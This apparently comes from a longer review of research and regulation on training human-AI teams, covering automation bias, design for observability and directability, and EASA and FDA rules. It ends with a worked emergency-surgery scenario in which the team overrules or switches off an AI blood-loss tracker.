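*Training Adaptive Teams* (Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen, 2010) compared three ways of training three-person crews who flew a simulated drone. In some crews, members learned each other's roles (cross-training). Other crews drilled a standard procedure, and the rest had "perturbation training", in which trainers disrupted the crew's usual ways of coordinating so that it had to find others. The crews then flew three test missions with unfamiliar problems. Cross-training increased what members knew about each other's work, but crews with perturbation training did best on two of the three missions. Crews that had drilled the procedure adapted least.

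In *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) had people swap roles with a robot. In the task, a person placed screws and the robot drilled them in. They swapped roles while practising in a virtual version, so the robot could learn from how the person did the drilling, and the person could see how the robot predicted screws would be placed. A comparison group trained the robot by rewarding or penalising its actions. When the 36 participants later worked with the real robot, the role-swapping pairs spent 71 percent more time working simultaneously than the comparison group, and the person spent 41 percent less time waiting.

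The experiment can't show that the people learned much about the robot. A demonstration gives a robot more information than a reward does, so the robot may simply have learned more. The task also had few possible plans, and nobody would be hurt if one went wrong.

Few people could do the job of an AI system that monitors dozens of measurements at once, but they could still learn something by trying it with only the system's inputs. For example, a nurse who watches only the camera picture and calls out how much the patient is bleeding will soon notice how much it leaves out. This suggestion would need testing.

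Rehearsing failures is more practical because a trainer can do it with any system that runs in a simulator. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated life-support plant with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced some of the program's rare failures in training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards. The training reduced the risk of following wrong advice, but the researchers warned that it might not eliminate that risk. *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams* (Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah, 2017) extended the idea to teams in which the human and the robot both learn by practising variations of a task. In experiments with 48 people, these teams then performed well on new variations.

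Ordinary practice would rarely show a team the failures it needs to learn about. Suppose a system that tracks bleeding fails in 40 percent of operations with heavy smoke from cauterising, and 2 percent of operations have heavy smoke. These failures then occur in 0.8 percent of all operations, so a team that rehearses 50 typical operations has only a 33 percent chance of seeing at least one. If the trainer chooses five smoky operations instead, the chance is 92 percent. The trainer also has to say how rare such operations are, or the team may leave the simulator thinking that the system hardly ever works. Choosing cases this way helps only with weaknesses that someone has already found.

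### Making a system easier to follow and correct

Designers can do some of the work instead of users. In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), Klein, Woods and colleagues argued that people and machines can coordinate only if they can predict and change each other's actions and maintain common ground. In human teams, this depends on an agreement to work together, which members keep even when it inconveniences them. A machine can't make that agreement as a person does, so its designers have to build in the behaviour that people expect the agreement to produce.

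Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) developed their Coactive Design method further by turning similar ideas into a procedure. Designers break a job into small steps and ask who could do each one and who could help. They then work out what each side needs to see of the other (observability), what it needs to expect (predictability) and what it needs to be able to change (directability).

For the bleeding tracker, observability could mean a display that shows both the estimated blood loss and whether the camera has a clear view. The tracker would be predictable if it always raised an alarm at the same level of blood loss, and directable if the surgeon could tell it to ignore water used for washing.

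The best evidence for the method is that its inventors' team beat 25 other teams in a 2013 competition for simulated disaster-response robots. The winners may also have been better programmers, so the result doesn't show how much the method helped.

Showing more of a system's reasons can backfire. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that a language model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The model cited sources, and the physicians judged whether each source supported the model's answer.

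| Situation | No supporting source | Supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: physician adopts the right answer | 34% | 77% |
| Physician right, model wrong: physician resists the wrong answer | 92% | 35% |

A source that supported the model's answer was associated with a gain of 43 points when the model was right and a loss of 57 points when it was wrong. If the source caused both changes, it would help on balance only where the model is right in more than 57 percent of such disagreements. But the physicians themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, and those who already found an answer convincing may have been more likely to see support for it.

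A system can also withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on written cases with clinicians from hospitals in nine US states. Withholding unreliable predictions reduced the harm from wrong advice overall, but clinicians also missed more problems. Some may have taken a missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong, as they might with a trusted colleague's silence.

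### Briefings, read-backs and checkpoints

A team can also state its plan and confirm important messages aloud. In closed-loop communication, one person says something, the other repeats it, and the first confirms it. Hagemann, Rieth and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI teams*, wrote that nobody had yet studied how this works between people and AI systems. They thought constant use might disrupt the work, and that the method might suit only important or delicate tasks.

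Formal checkpoints have had more testing in human teams, with mixed results. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) studied a checklist that has the team pause before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre. After eight hospitals around the world adopted it, the death rate fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent. However, *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) found no clear fall in deaths after hospitals there were required to adopt checklists. A team can tick every box without listening, and this could also happen when an AI system reads out the checklist.

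Teams also have to decide whether the person or the AI gives an opinion first. One reason to ask the person first is that people may stop thinking for themselves once they have heard the AI's opinion. But *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI's opinion came first or second. What clinicians tell an AI system can also push it towards bad advice as well as good, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) warn in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. A team that wants an independent opinion from the AI may therefore have to withhold its own at first.

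Feedback has the clearest evidence from everyday practice. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a program that reviewed clinicians' decisions during visits and marked serious problems in red. Over the study, the share of visits that began with a red mark fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who saw the warnings, but stayed between 45 and 50 percent among those who did not. Clinicians who saw the warnings had evidently changed what they did before any warning appeared.

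The clinicians may have become better at their work, or only better at avoiding what the program marks. The program's ratings matched clinicians' own judgements of severity, which makes real improvement more likely. Either way, practising clinicians learned to anticipate an AI system from regular, specific feedback, without taking a course. Not all of them did, and those who left the most red marks unresolved seemed to lose interest towards the end.

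An AI system might also coach a team. The National Academies cite Hinski (2017), in which coaching on when to share information improved teamwork in mock resuscitations. That supports prompting people at the right moments, but it isn't evidence that more patients would survive.

### Training again after an update

An update can make an AI system give wrong answers to questions where users had learned to trust it, so users may need new training for each version. Similarly, airline pilots who move to another variant of the same aircraft take "differences training", which covers only what has changed.

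A hospital could do the same for an AI system by running the old and new versions on the same archived cases and sorting the changes by what users must do differently. If the new version is better at cases the team already checks by hand, nobody has to learn anything straight away. If it is worse at cases the team no longer checks, the hospital should rehearse those cases before deploying it. Since nobody can reliably predict which answers an update will break, the archive has to be large and include rare cases.

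If a supplier updates its model every month and each person needs an hour of retraining each time, a team of 30 would spend a total of 360 hours a year on it. Hospitals might reasonably ask for fewer updates instead, even if that means using a less accurate model for longer. The case for retraining is based on experiments that showed the damage an update can do, not on trials of the training itself.

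### What regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance document *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024, sets out in detail how an AI system should behave as part of a crew. It distinguishes cooperation from collaboration. In cooperation, the system helps a pilot with the pilot's own goal, and they divide the work in a set pattern. In collaboration, the pilot and the system share awareness of the situation, discuss solutions and can redistribute the work as they go.

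A collaborating system should ask the crew to check any decision that procedures require a second person to confirm. If the crew's plan is poor, the system should propose a better one, give its reasons and accept a refusal. If it uses speech, it should wait its turn unless it has something more urgent to report. If a pilot's reply or actions suggest a misunderstanding, the system should repeat the message, rephrase it or switch to another channel, such as a display. These requirements cover much of what Clark and Brennan called grounding.

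EASA also counts training as a form of explanation. Pilots who have learned how a system works can interpret its actions in flight, when there may be no time for an explanation. A system that can lower the landing gear by itself should notify the crew first, because lowered gear changes how the aircraft flies. When time is critical, however, EASA sees no benefit in an explanation at that moment. Operators should adapt their training to AI, and pilots' licences should take account of it.

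These are goals for designers, and some are well beyond the demonstrated abilities of AI systems. For example, EASA wants a collaborating system to detect a pilot's poor decision in an emergency and propose a better one in time for the pilot to act. The system would have to tell a bad decision from a good one made for reasons it can't observe, and language models have been poor at inferring people's private reasoning.

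EASA's guidance isn't binding, but *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the agency's plan for its future rules, makes the guidance the basis for those rules. EASA published the first proposed rules in November 2025. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the public could comment until March, and EASA had not yet responded as of September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general rules to specific parts of aviation. In June, EASA also released a draft of its next guidance, which covers systems that operate with little or no human intervention.

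EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific regulators in September that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested asking applicants whether the role they expect a person to play is realistic when things go wrong. The same question is worth asking about the bleeding tracker, since a surgeon with both hands in a wound can't study a display.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, reports that EASA would not allow certified systems to learn during operation. Developers would train them offline and introduce updates through a documented process. This would protect crews from a system that changes without warning, but the crew would have to do all the adapting, whereas two pilots adjust to each other.

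The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, and warned against rules that could give AI systems even limited authority in safety-critical work. EASA's scheme, by contrast, allows for systems that make decisions and act under human oversight. The two positions may have much the same effect if the crew has a minute to refuse a system's action, but not if it has only a second.

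Medical regulators also have to deal with updates. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers include a plan for future changes when they first apply for approval of an AI device. The plan must describe the changes and how the manufacturer will test them. This controls which updates reach hospitals, but each hospital still has to make sure that the people in the operating theatre know what has changed.

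### An emergency operation

Suppose an emergency surgical team is treating a car-crash patient who is bleeding into the abdomen. The team works with an AI system that estimates blood loss from a camera above the table and the volume in the suction bottle, and proposes actions aloud. The following plan illustrates how the replacements above could be combined, but no one has tested it as a whole.

The team holds a 40-second briefing while the nurse lays out the instruments. The surgeon says she will try to repair the damage, but if the patient loses more than 1.5 litres of blood, she will pack the abdomen with swabs to slow the bleeding and finish the repair another day. The anaesthetist says the tracker is working and its software hasn't changed since the last rehearsal. He reminds everyone that it can't detect blood behind the bowel or in used swabs, and that it counts washing water as blood.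 They agree that the surgeon will respond to the tracker's proposals about the operation and the anaesthetist will respond to those about transfusion.

The team has also settled in advance who decides what.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who can challenge it | What the AI may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the repair or pack the abdomen | Surgeon | Anyone; the anaesthetist can insist on a pause if the patient is unstable | Propose it once and give the estimated loss |
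| Give blood | Anaesthetist | Anyone | Propose it, and alert the blood bank to prepare |
| Reject a proposal from the AI | The person responsible for answering it | Anyone | Confirm the rejection, and speak again only if the situation changes |
| Switch the AI off | Anaesthetist | Surgeon | Show clearly that it is off |

Twenty minutes in, the tracker reports a loss of 1.8 litres and proposes packing. The nurse says that half a litre of that is washing water, which makes the real loss about 1.3 litres, so the surgeon rejects the proposal and carries on. The tracker confirms the rejection and subtracts the water. The team can wait until later to explain to it why the surgeon disagreed.

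Ten minutes later, the patient's blood pressure falls, but the tracker's estimate hardly changes. The team has rehearsed hidden bleeding, so the anaesthetist says the tracker may be missing blood. The surgeon looks behind the bowel, finds the blood and packs the abdomen, although the tracker hasn't recommended it. A team that had come to trust the tracker might have looked for another cause of the falling pressure.

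Afterwards, the team spends three minutes comparing the tracker's log with what happened. They record that it overestimated after the washing and missed the blood behind the bowel, and send both cases to the person who runs the rehearsals. They also review the proposals they rejected. A rejection that turned out badly may still have been sensible given what they knew, so a bad outcome alone isn't a reason to accept the tracker's proposals next time.

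The team rehearses situations it would otherwise meet too rarely to learn from. In one drill, the tracker is right but everyone is too busy to answer. In others, washing water sets off a false alarm, the tracker fails without warning, it misses hidden bleeding, or it makes a proposal that two people each assume the other has answered. After an update, the team repeats the drills in which the new version behaves differently. A hospital could score these rehearsals with and without the tracker before using it on patients, which would supply some of the missing evidence about experts in realistic conditions.

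### The cost in time

One objection is that shared mental models are valuable because they save time on talking, so a team that replaces them with briefings, read-backs and rules loses that time. Using AI can also take time. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer over them.

Whether a check is worth the time depends on what it might prevent. If it takes *c* seconds, has a probability *p* of catching a mistake, and the mistake would cost *L* seconds to put right, it saves time on average when

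*p* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a read-back takes 5 seconds and starting the wrong procedure would waste two minutes. The read-back then saves time on average if it catches a mistake more than once in every 24 uses. If the nurse hands over the wrong scissors, correcting the mistake takes about 3 seconds, so a read-back would lose time even if she were wrong every time. The team should therefore read back the decision to pack the abdomen but hand over scissors without a read-back. For mistakes that could kill the patient, a check can be worth making even when it loses time on average, as long as the delay isn't itself dangerous.

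Five seconds of discussion during a severe bleed could do far more harm than forty seconds of briefing before the first cut. Klein, Woods and colleagues included the effort of coordination among their ten challenges, because a machine that constantly needs attention can take more effort than it saves. Briefings and rehearsals help by moving discussion to a time when the team can safely talk.

With enough practice, explicit rules can produce implicit coordination. If the team has rehearsed the tracker's tone for "blood loss has passed the limit", the nurse can reach for the swabs as soon as she hears it, without knowing how the tracker works or having worked with it for years. But this covers only situations the team has rehearsed. In an unexpected one, members of a familiar human team can still rely on what they know of each other, while a team with an AI may have to stop and talk.

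Sometimes there is no time for a spoken warning, as when a robot arm and a surgeon both move towards a torn artery. For such cases, the hospital can limit the robot to a few fixed movements that the surgeon has memorised, or keep it out of the wound until she calls for it.
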